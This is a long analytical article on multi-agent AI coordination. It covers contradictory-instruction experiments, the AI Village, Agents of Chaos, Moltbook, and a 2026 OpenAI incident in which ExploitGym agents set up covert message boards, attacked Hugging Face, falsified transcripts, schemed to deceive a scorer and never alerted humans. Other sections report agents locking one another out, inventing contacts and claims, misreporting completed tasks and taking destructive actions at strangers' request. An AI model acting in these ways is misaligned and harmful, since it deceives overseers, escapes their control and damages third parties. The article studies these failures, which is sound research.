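| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, told of each other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, with free messaging | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two at once, with messages at set points | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
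| Two at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

Telling the agents about each other did not produce a statistically significant improvement, and letting them exchange messages helped little. The agents usually discussed the right subject, and 59% of conversations about contradictory requests reached a concrete agreement. But they tended to check for messages only at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and they read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. Sometimes they agreed on a correct design and still failed, for example because each left the merging to the other.

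Taking turns worked much better because the second agent could see the first agent's finished changes. Giving each agent a second turn raised the cost without a significant improvement. Taking turns is also impractical for large populations, since the last of 100 agents would have to wait for the other 99.

When Mediratta and colleagues showed agents a history of who had changed what, the share of turns in which an agent overwrote its predecessor's work doubled from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents compared the earlier edits with their own request and took them for failed attempts at it. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it. Agents that know only their own request may therefore mistake another agent's work for incompetence, a milder misreading than the one in Anthropic's experiment, where agents saw hostility.

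Agents benefited most from knowing each other's requests, though this arrangement was also the most expensive. In 85% of these conversations about contradictory requests, the agents decided which of them would own the disputed code. In 15% of conversations, one agent carried out both requests while the other withdrew. Unlike the losers of the Mythos 5 contests, an agent that withdrew left its user's request with an agent that intended to fulfil it. An operator could therefore gain more by requiring agents to exchange their users' requests before they start than by only giving them a mailbox.

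Neither study mixed different models. A different model might be harder to predict, but it might also think of an explanation that three copies of the same model would all miss. The agents also had nobody to ask, though many of Anthropic's agents called for a person once they had stopped fighting. A useful next experiment would let each agent contact its user, who would take an hour to reply, and test whether agents ask before they first interfere with one another or only afterwards.

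*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* adds that the researchers deliberately created the contradiction and gave the agents administrator access, which made the lockouts possible. The experiment can show how agents behave once such a conflict begins, but its percentages don't measure how often conflicts begin in practice.

### Whether more capable models coordinate better

Greater capability helps when agents don't depend on one another. In the vulnerability search, the forum group running Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities, while the one running Opus 4.8 found 41. In May 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the more capable of the two models overall.

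When agents depend on one another, the evidence that more capable models cooperate better is mixed. In the contradictory-instructions experiment, Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model at its June release, reached the most truces, and the two oldest models did worst. But the Mythos models often locked the others out before reaching a truce, and Anthropic warns that more capable agents can resort to force more quickly. In the game experiment, Mythos Preview avoided clashes by working alone, while Sonnet 5, from a smaller and cheaper line than Opus, managed to share code.

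Good behaviour in tests of single agents also does not reliably predict good coordination. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but behind some of its other models. Mythos 5 scored slightly worse on alignment than Mythos Preview, yet it was the model that nearly always reached a truce.

Mediratta and colleagues examined the link between skill and coordination more directly by giving agents the tests that would later be used to judge their code, so they could find and fix their own errors. A single Opus 4.8 agent with both requests succeeded on 98% of contradictory pairs, compared with 38% for two agents working separately, each with the tests for its own half. Across the parallel conditions, 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs involved two halves that each worked on its own, so better programming would not have prevented them.

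The software around the model also affects the results. In Claude Code, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 Flash solved 71% of contradictory pairs as a single agent and 16% as two agents unaware of each other. In OpenAI's Codex, it solved 60% as a single agent and 25% as two.

Newer models still seem to do worse together than alone. *CooperBench* (January 2026) found that pairs of agents on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which knew about each other and could communicate, succeeded on 25% of its tasks, about 50% lower than one agent doing both halves. In Mediratta and colleagues' later study, Opus 4.8 pairs that could message each other freely did 27% worse than a single agent on complementary requests and 68% worse on contradictory ones. The two studies used different tasks, so their figures can't show whether coordination has improved, but it was still a serious problem in the later study.

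Mythos 5's truces may also result partly from training largely unrelated to general capability. Anthropic could have taught its newer models to cooperate, or cooperation could have developed as a side effect of other training. Comparing models released months apart can't separate these explanations. A much better test would be to train two versions of one model and give only one of them practice at resolving disputes.

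## Long-running communities of agents under observation

Anthropic's game-building agents ran together for 12 hours, and its agents with contradictory instructions ran for four. In a few other communities, agents have kept their names and memories for weeks or months, so a mistake made one week can affect what they do the next. People have studied three of these closely: the AI Village, Agents of Chaos and Moltbook.

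### The AI Village

AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI can do, opened the AI Village on 2 April 2025 with four agents that ran for two hours each weekday. By the time Kozobarich described it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, 27 agents were running for eight hours a day. Each of the 27 runs on a different model, according to *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, a 2026 post by the Village's team. The Village is therefore better evidence about memory and long-term coordination than about the effects of shared weights.

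Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that every agent has its own Linux computer, an email account, internet access and a group chat with the others. After about 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down whatever it wants to remember, and its next session starts with those notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent shortens them. It can also search the Village's history, but Kozobarich found that agents wrote exhaustive records and seldom went back to them.

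Staff usually set a new goal each Monday and then send one to four more messages during the week. Many goals are shared, such as organising an event, and some are competitive, such as a chess tournament. Until the summer of 2025, anyone watching could also write in the group chat. These visitors helped the agents when they got stuck, sent them on random errands and occasionally trolled them.

Every few weeks, the agents choose their own goals. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes one such week, when they worked on generative art, news digests and bots that fetched NASA pictures. They had trouble with their software, often because of their own mistakes, but they had little reason for conflict because each had its own computer and their projects were unrelated.

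Even when the agents competed to earn the most from selling merchandise, agents from every model family helped one another. The Village's team points out that nobody rewards or selects the agents for succeeding, so their helpfulness is weak evidence about agents whose clients stand to lose money. In 2026, the agents cooperated in some contests and competed in others, and the team does not yet know why.

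### The contact list that never existed

In May 2025, the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. While they looked for guests, OpenAI's o3 mentioned a 93-person mailing list that it had made up. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes what followed. o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents themselves and the help desk.

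On 13 June, a staff member also corrected the agents' related belief that the sign-up form had received responses which were later lost. In a message that appears in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), the staff member explained that one agent had probably hallucinated this and that all of them had then recorded it in their memories. Three days later, Opus 4 opened the actual form and found eight real sign-ups. Twenty-three people came to the event.

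Each step made the next mistake easier to make. Sonnet's empty file looked like evidence that a full one had existed. Once the agents had saved the belief in their notes, they started every session with it. Four sets of notes that agreed looked like four independent sources, but all of them went back to o3. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky attributes the spread to sycophantic agreement and says the episode took more than eight hours of every agent's time.

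When an agent summarises, it can also leave out doubts it once had about a belief. It may note that it "checked the document thoroughly" without mentioning that it could open only half of it. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the Village's agents, wrote of reading its own notes: "I will act as though the compression is lossless." Kozobarich describes a similar incident in which agents searched for another hallucinated document and interpreted a human correction as gaslighting. An agent later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents had chosen "to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

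Agents can also exaggerate a claim as they repeat it. During a project to reduce poverty, the agents built a website that checked whether people were eligible for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automatic. The agents recorded the reply as "social proof" that their tool was useful and made a note to mention it in future emails. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

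Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails during this project and another, and most of the emails contained invented claims. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had made up many of the addresses. AI Digest now requires agents to get approval before contacting anyone who has not written to them first.

Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had not invented resources the way o3 had, and that models from late 2025 were generally more truthful. But better models may not remove false beliefs already in a group's records, as the agents discovered in February 2026.

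### From nine copies of one task to a shared log

AI Digest has published an account of four days that month in which agents were free to choose their work. A Claude model wrote the account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors. On the first day, about nine agents began writing the same code, a standard set of safety notices for the Village's websites. They proposed competing versions, and an incorrect hyphen broke the web addresses without producing an error message. Half the agents said that GPT-5.2's proposal existed and half said it didn't, because only agents who had logged in could see it.

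On the third day, Claude Opus 4.6 discovered that an agent could publish a website from any code repository it had created. The agents had long believed that only administrators could do this, and had been waiting for staff to do it. A staff member confirmed the discovery, and Opus 4.6 corrected 18 files in the Village's handbook. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed seven attempts to submit a correction to a single section. Any agent that had created a repository could have tested the belief by trying to publish from it, but the handbook gave them little reason to try.

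The fourth day went much better. About a dozen agents were adding entries to a log of the Village's history, which was a single file, so their changes could easily conflict. To avoid this, each agent announced in the chat which entry numbers it was taking, such as 437 to 445, downloaded the latest version of the file before adding its entries, and told the others when it had finished. The log grew from 276 entries to 487 in one day, or about 18 new entries per agent, and the agents fixed the few conflicts within minutes.

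The log was easier to divide among the agents than the safety notices because it consisted of separate entries that they could claim by number. They needed only one set of safety notices, so somebody had to do the work while the others held back. With the log, the agents had in effect invented the rule that agent k takes slot k, which solves the time-slot game. Even so, most of the Village spent most of a day on record-keeping.

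The agents kept duplicating work after that. At a public event in June 2026, an organiser asked for a one-page guide for two helpers, and both Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash took on the job. AI Digest (2026) reports that this happened several times that day. Shared weights can't explain the duplication, because the two agents ran on different companies' models. Each had seen the same request and responded at once. Memory also caused delays. When the organiser cued Opus 4.8 to welcome the guests, it took 69 seconds to respond because it was updating its notes.

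### Agents of Chaos

The Village's agents all answer to the same staff, so the wishes of different principals seldom conflict. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents that had to deal with owners, strangers and one another. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and shared a server on Discord, a group chat service. The other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a separate server. Each agent had its own virtual machine, files and email account, and its own owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. The agents could rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, sometimes making ordinary requests and sometimes trying to make them fail.

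In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but later revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was. The researcher then asked Ash to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. Under continued pressure, it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, and did so again when Ash asked a second time. Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail, but did not properly check that the secret was gone.

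Ash asked for confirmation before doing something drastic, but it asked the person who wanted the email deleted. The mailbox belonged to Ash's owner, who had a much better claim to decide, but Ash never consulted them. When several people can give agents instructions, a rule that agents must confirm destructive actions also has to specify whose confirmation counts.

Shapira and colleagues found other agents that obeyed people with no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information or reported tasks as complete when they weren't. They also report that unsafe practices and libellous claims passed from one agent to another. In a case that Kozobarich recounts, two agents correctly rejected an attempt to deceive them, and each treated the other's agreement as confirmation. But both had relied on the same evidence of identity, so if that evidence had been false, both would have been wrong.

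People started most of what the agents did. The software woke each agent every 30 minutes and let it schedule its own work, but the agents rarely acted on their own and usually asked for instructions. Simple requests took days to get right. One agent, told to check its email and reply when appropriate, kept answering the same messages because nobody had told it when to stop. Its owner eventually limited it to unread mail.

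The study deliberately looked for failures. One example proves that a failure is possible, but the study can't show how often such failures happen, and Shapira and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also ignored the security advice for OpenClaw, the open-source program that ran the agents. OpenClaw is meant for one person's use, and its developers warn against giving strangers direct access to an agent. The results are most relevant to people who connect a personal assistant to a group chat despite that warning.

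### How social Moltbook was

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. According to Shapira and colleagues, 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks. Agents post, comment and vote through a programming interface while people watch. Some observers saw the site as the beginning of an AI society, so researchers soon began testing whether the agents were really interacting.

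Studies of these communities disagree about how much the agents influenced one another. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. But they rarely had real conversations and often didn't behave like the characters they claimed to be. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents adapted little to feedback or to one another, and that none had lasting influence.

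Part of the disagreement may come from how unevenly agents received attention. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts drew 96.64% of all upvotes, which leaves about 3% for the other 90% of posts. Agents could be very sensitive to upvotes and still hardly change on average, because most of them received almost none. Agents might also adopt a community's norms without influencing one another, by following the community's description of itself or imitating similar forums in their training data.

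*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that Moltbook may be mostly "a thin simulacrum of human online behavior", or that agents may have social behaviour that looks very different from human conversation. There is more evidence for the first interpretation. According to *The Moltbook Files* (2026), earlier studies found that agents drifted away from their assigned roles towards the general habits of their training data, and towards the kinds of post that were getting upvotes. This kind of influence does not require a sustained exchange between any two agents.

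It is also unclear how many Moltbook posts came from agents acting alone. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* treats the site as a society without human participants. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) disputes this, because anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a security firm's report that a database had exposed millions of these keys. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the site. An analysis of the first three days concluded that it was "fundamentally ambiguous" whether people or agents had written the content.

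This makes the most dramatic posts the least reliable evidence, because people had the strongest motive to write or invent them. The finding that agents seldom held conversations is probably more reliable, because a person posting through an agent to attract attention would not obviously make thousands of other agents less talkative. Even so, an owner's instructions could affect how often an agent replies, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) examines whether the site's structure came from interactions between agents or from promotion and coordination by outsiders.

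### Comparing the three communities

| | AI Village | Agents of Chaos | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4, later 27 | 6 | Over 2 million registered |
| Models | 27, one agent each | 2, with four agents and two | Whatever the owners chose |
| Persistence | Since April 2025, with lasting memory | Two weeks, running all day | Since January 2026, but most studies cover the first weeks |
| Human involvement | Weekly goals and a few messages; open chat at first | People began most actions | Unknown and hard to detect |
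| Records | Chat, memories and computer sessions, on request | Chat and session logs for individual cases | Public posts, comments and votes |

Agents of Chaos comes closest to a population of copies with separate objectives, because four of its agents shared a model and agents answered to owners. But all four were on one server and both Claude agents were on the other, so any difference in behavior between the two groups could have come from the model, the server or its users.

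The Village has by far the best records. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* contains about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memories and 1.14 million computer actions with the agents' accompanying messages. Researchers can check an agent's claim against a screenshot of what it did. Tekofsky and colleagues at AI Digest reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 (about one in 1,700) in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. That count excludes falsehoods that agents told without such an intention, as o3 apparently did when it invented the mailing list.

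### Why long observation seldom establishes causes

*Emergence World* (2026), which presents a simulated world for long-running agents, argues that some group behaviour emerges only over weeks and that short tasks can't measure it. The Village supports a narrower version of this claim. A short experiment could have caught o3 inventing a mailing list, which took only a moment, but it would have missed the four days of searching and the failed corrections. It also wouldn't have shown how an agent's past changes its judgement. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly recorded its own misclicks as software faults, so it came to expect faults and interpreted the next misclick as another one. It spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped, and its complaints made other agents doubt their own computers.

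The causes of such events are much harder to establish. Agents in the Village raised $1,984 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, when the models were far more capable. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) suggests that fewer people were following the project, partly because they could no longer join the chat and partly because AI agents were no longer a novelty. That is plausible, but the models, the audience and the rules had all changed between the two fundraisers, so the totals alone aren't enough to determine which change mattered most.

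Even a comparison within one week can be ambiguous. In March 2026, staff split the agents into two rooms and told each to improve its own copy of the same game. AI Digest's *Test your game to make it as fun and functional* (2026) reports that one room created a coherent fantasy world, while the other added achievements, factions and an arena. The rooms started from the same code, but one had three of the most capable models and the other had the remaining agents. Each room also had its own lead designers, one for each of the first three days. The games could have differed because of the models, the lead designers or chance, since each room worked through the week only once.

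AI Digest has run some comparisons that come closer to experiments. In a contest to complete as many online games as possible, agents told one another which games they were winning, and those that copied the successful choices scored more than they would have alone. When staff repeated the contest without the shared information, agents stuck with whichever game they had found first, which is good evidence that the chat changed what they did. In a few other tests, a single agent pursuing one of the Village's goals was usually about as effective as the whole group. Staff also ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 with different software for four months and noticed no major difference in competence, which suggests that the Village's software was not limiting the agents much.

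The Village's saved memories would allow a stronger test. Researchers could copy a group of agents at the moment a false belief appeared, delete the belief from the notes in half of the copies, and run each version several times. If only the agents with the original notes kept searching for the mailing list, memory would be the cause. The researchers would have to run the test before companies retired the original models, because a newer model might never have believed in the list.

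## The 2026 incident in which 1,200 agents organised themselves

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI set up their own communication channel, unlike the AI Village's agents, which got their group chat from the staff. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each agent had its own score, so their objectives were separate, but one agent's success did not make another's less likely.

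OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into parts of its systems, and some falsified small parts of their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues at the AI testing organisation METR and the safety research group Redwood Research estimate that about 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

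The 1,200 agents made up at most 6% of the population, assuming "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, so their behaviour may not be typical of the rest.

### How the agents found one another

OpenAI traces the habit to May, when an agent in training needed a protein database file it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the shared store of software packages to ask for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. In late June, security staff linked unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

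By the next afternoon, some agents had a new channel. That night, an agent that knew nothing about it started another, which became the main board. Two copies of one model with the same tools and similar problems could easily have the same idea. But the research model had been in training while the earlier boards existed, so its agents may have been repeating a habit from training.

The founder of the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded the task was impossible, and in its first message it asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, about 22 each. The founder apparently thought they had all discovered messaging independently, but its own message had prompted them.

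Many of the agents were stuck. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, because the flaw can't be used to reach the hidden text. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, partly because they had more time to look around.

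Sharing a model probably made the board easier for the agents to use. The founder's first message was so terse that an outsider could hardly have understood it, yet other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that copies working on similar tasks already have much of the necessary context.

### An obstacle that did not exist

Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

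Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive a scorer they had imagined. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to find information about how the scorer worked.

The false belief was hard to correct because testing it meant submitting an answer, which ended the agent's run. An agent that passed could not come back and tell the others. The agents also called any agent that had seen an answer "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would disqualify that agent, and they warned newcomers not to look. Unlike in the AI Village, nobody was in the conversation to correct them.

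### Names, requests and a coordinator

Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages and files by searching for typical wordings:

| Content | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 50% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
| Coordination, such as plans, assignments and holds | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

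Agents chose their own names, often based on their task numbers, and replied to one another by name. In one exchange, an agent asked another for a method it seemed to have. The second agent said it didn't have the method but offered to review the first agent's work if it sent the details. Agents with the same task could recognise one another by their names, and some formed teams with their "exact duplicates".

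About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the founder's task and a much larger computing budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder decided that the new agent could take over the research and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. With the file, the new agent did not have to repeat the founder's checks, but it also inherited the false belief about the scorer, which the founder had passed on as fact.

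The successor complained of "too many duplicate efforts", a common problem among copies, and began to hand out work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues chose at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

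Half of the agents' traffic was information sharing and only 5% was explicit coordination, so the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* is only partly right. The group was more like a noticeboard, though a few agents also acted as managers. No agent could make another obey, and neither could the CEO in Anthropic's game-building experiment. OpenAI's agents may have followed the successor because it had the best notes and useful work to offer.

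It is unclear how much the group depended on its managers. Early on 12 July, the attack's 11 most important coordinators all stopped running, and activity soon fell. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, probably because of some outside process, and the attack had not produced the information the group wanted.

### How mailboxes spread

At first, every message went into one long list. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could reply to it and announced this on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had trouble with the length of the list and came up with the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. It told others how to leave messages in its own mailbox. It then tried to reply to a colleague's mailbox, but the colleague didn't have one yet.

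The idea was useful only if a second agent adopted it, and about five hours later the colleague left a message and set up a mailbox too. Later that day, a third agent created one, and within seven minutes a fourth looked at it and copied the design. The fourth agent's mailbox eventually held 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had posted about 19,500 entries in mailboxes.

Mailboxes, unlike names in the naming game, solved a problem that got worse as the board grew, so agents had a reason to adopt them even before most others did. This may be why two agents invented them independently and why the idea persisted after it first failed.

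### Holds, vetoes and signatures

The agents shared files and machines, so they developed rules to avoid undoing one another's work. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off on changing it, or veto a plan.

These rules worked well in one case where an agent went missing. A team relied on a shared file that only one member, B, was supposed to write to. The file disappeared, and B did not respond. Another member, D, had a copy but wondered whether breaking the single-writer rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It remembered that another agent had once waited for a set time before stepping in. D tested its copy, announced a countdown and, when no one vetoed the plan, restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and agreed not to write to the file.

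Another agent used D's countdown procedure badly. It proposed a riskier action and said it would proceed unless somebody vetoed it, but it waited only about 40 seconds. Nobody replied, so it went ahead. Silence is evidence of consent only if the others have had time to read the message. If five agents knew enough to object and each checked the board once every ten minutes, at independent times, the chance that at least one would see the proposal within 40 seconds is about 29%. Within ten minutes, all five would see it.

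Some agents ignored the rules. One agent had asked for a hold on changes to a shared repository, found that somebody had changed it anyway, and concluded that whoever did it was reckless or malicious. Anthropic's agents with contradictory instructions had jumped to similar conclusions. This agent wanted to reverse the change at once, but it also planned to post a veto, which Anthropic's agents could not do.

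On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered something the other agent had not intended. Anyone could post under any name, so some agents began to use digital signatures. Each published a code, called a public key, and signed its messages with a matching private key. Other agents could then check that a signed message came from whoever had published the public key. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages.

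A signature couldn't show who had first used a name or whether its owner had any right to give orders. It also helped only if agents checked it, and at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A later group of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and also adopted signatures, so the custom outlasted many of the agents that started it.

### Why agents with separate tasks helped one another

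The agents' objectives were separate but not opposed. A general way to get past the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and they could all have used it, unlike a slot in Anthropic's job queues, which only one agent could use at a time.

Sharing a discovery also took very little effort, since an agent that had already found something only had to post it. Most help on the board was of this kind, and Wijk and colleagues found few explicit trades of favours. They didn't notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing, although agents did prefer projects that would help with their own tasks.

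To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts could assign several motives to each agent, and assigned 3.7 on average.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records from private datasets | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
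| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

The analysts judged that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Nobody checked the labels in detail, and the first two motives are hard to tell apart, but small errors can't explain the gap between 97 and 21. Most agents appear to have joined because they thought the attack would help with their own tasks, and a minority also mentioned the good of the group.

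### Agents that gave up their own runs

Self-interest is a poorer explanation of what some agents did next. Several projects needed volunteers for experiments that could end the volunteer's run. The successor often told an agent to recruit volunteers, and these recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or thought they were already disqualified.

One volunteer agreed to try something that could permanently crash its system, and promised to report the result. Its transcript ends just after the experiment, and it never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. Another volunteer was allowed to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath".

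One volunteer with a very large remaining budget worried that it would be giving up its own chance of success. After others urged it to go ahead, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A colleague reminded the agent that it was poisoned and that the result would save "hundreds". The agent weighed a gut feeling against fairness and decided to keep its promise, though Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it ran the experiment. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes agents pressuring one another into such sacrifices "in a very human way".

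An agent doesn't have to care much about others to make this choice. Suppose that it has a probability s of passing its own test, and that its experiment would raise the probability of passing by d for each of n other agents. If it values another agent's pass at v times its own, it does better to give up its run when

n × d × v > s

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its own test, and volunteering would raise the chances of 300 other agents by 1 percentage point each. It should volunteer if v is above 0.017, which means valuing another agent's success at only about 2% of its own. An agent that thinks it has no chance of passing gives up nothing by volunteering, so any concern for others is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, concern for a copy guarantees cooperation only when v is above 2/3.

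The sacrifices are therefore good evidence that some agents valued others' success, but weak evidence that they valued it much. After others had already taken similar risks, an agent that had come up with one type of risky experiment decided not to run its own version. It made this decision minutes before submitting its answer, because it thought the danger to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

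Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research who did not work on the investigation, told Gizmodo, "I was surprised by the degree of altruism between these agents." There had been earlier signs of loyalty between agents. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports a study from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses in which agents tried to save others from deletion even when this conflicted with their task. OpenAI's agents did almost the reverse when they urged a peer to end its run, and they seem to have been more loyal to the group's project than to its individual members.

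### Disputed causes

Agents often wrote of helping their "peers" or the "collective", an attitude OpenAI attributes to training. It trained the research model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities. It also trains its frontier models to divide up work with subagents, using an official messaging tool. When the company reviewed past training, it found rare cases in which agents had communicated through improvised channels while the tool was switched off, and training had reinforced this behaviour. During one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, became much more common.

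This explanation has the most direct evidence, because OpenAI could examine the training records. But the company was explaining its own incident, and it has not reported comparing the model with a similar one that had no training in collaboration. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* points out that the simplest version of this story does not explain why an agent would give up its own score. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever earns a reward, should teach an agent to raise that score. The essay suggests that cooperative training could teach such sacrifices. For example, suppose three agents receive the sum of their scores as a shared reward. If one gives up 1 point so that the other two gain 2 each, the shared reward rises by 3, and training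 strengthens the sacrifice. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI does not say how it divided rewards between agents, and it had some details about the model's training removed from Wijk and colleagues' account.

Anderson would find the behaviour less worrying if it came mostly from subagent training than if agents had learned to coordinate as a general strategy for achieving their objectives. A developer can change one kind of training, but a general strategy could develop wherever cooperation is useful.

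Another possibility is that the agents cooperated because they were copies and expected one another to reason alike, as Hofstadter's superrational players do. *Liquid intelligence* argues that experiments count against this explanation. It cites Long and Teplica's public goods games, which its author repeated with GPT Sol, but it describes their results in two contradictory ways. Long and Teplica's original results were mixed, and Sol accounted for only about 5% of the attackers.

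The board is better evidence on this point, because Sol agents used it alongside agents on the research model, so the cooperation did not require identical weights. Most agents also had a simpler reason to cooperate, since they could benefit from the group's work without predicting anyone's choices. Only the sacrifices need the superrational explanation, but the volunteers' recorded reasoning is mostly about fairness, promises and how little they had left to lose.

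Peer influence may have added to all of these causes. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued, citing the impossible task and "peers doing it". Anderson's caution applies here, since most of these agents had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. A useful comparison would be with agents that had impossible tasks but never found the board. If few of those agents tried to break into outside systems, that would suggest the group had a large effect.

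### Why no agent told a human

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of reporting the cheating or the attack to a person. They found between three and six, or less than 0.5%, and none of those agents acted on the thought or looked for a way to make a report. One reasoned that reporting exposed login details was not its task. Another noted that it had no user to notify.

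Some of the agents showed scruples. One refused to take part after it recognised the activity as malicious. Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, on ethical grounds, but went on using stolen access. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent that had proposed it obeyed.

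The veto shows that the group could restrain its members, but both agents treated the board as the authority on what was allowed. The board's members were poorly placed to judge the attack because they had an interest in it. Many of Anthropic's agents with contradictory instructions did call for a person after they stopped fighting. Their dispute had harmed them all and a person could settle it, whereas a person who learned of the board would probably have shut it down. But OpenAI's agents rarely wrote about hiding from people, so fear of being stopped may not explain their silence. Many may never have thought of telling a person.

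### How far the evidence reaches

OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In preliminary experiments afterwards, it found that the instructions and software it provides to customers could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This improvement is large for one agent but may be smaller for a population.

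If each of 20,000 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a message board, it is practically certain that at least one will. If the chance falls a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000, the probability that at least one will is still about 18%. Later agents only have to find the board. A safeguard that works well on single agents would also have to prevent these later agents from joining.

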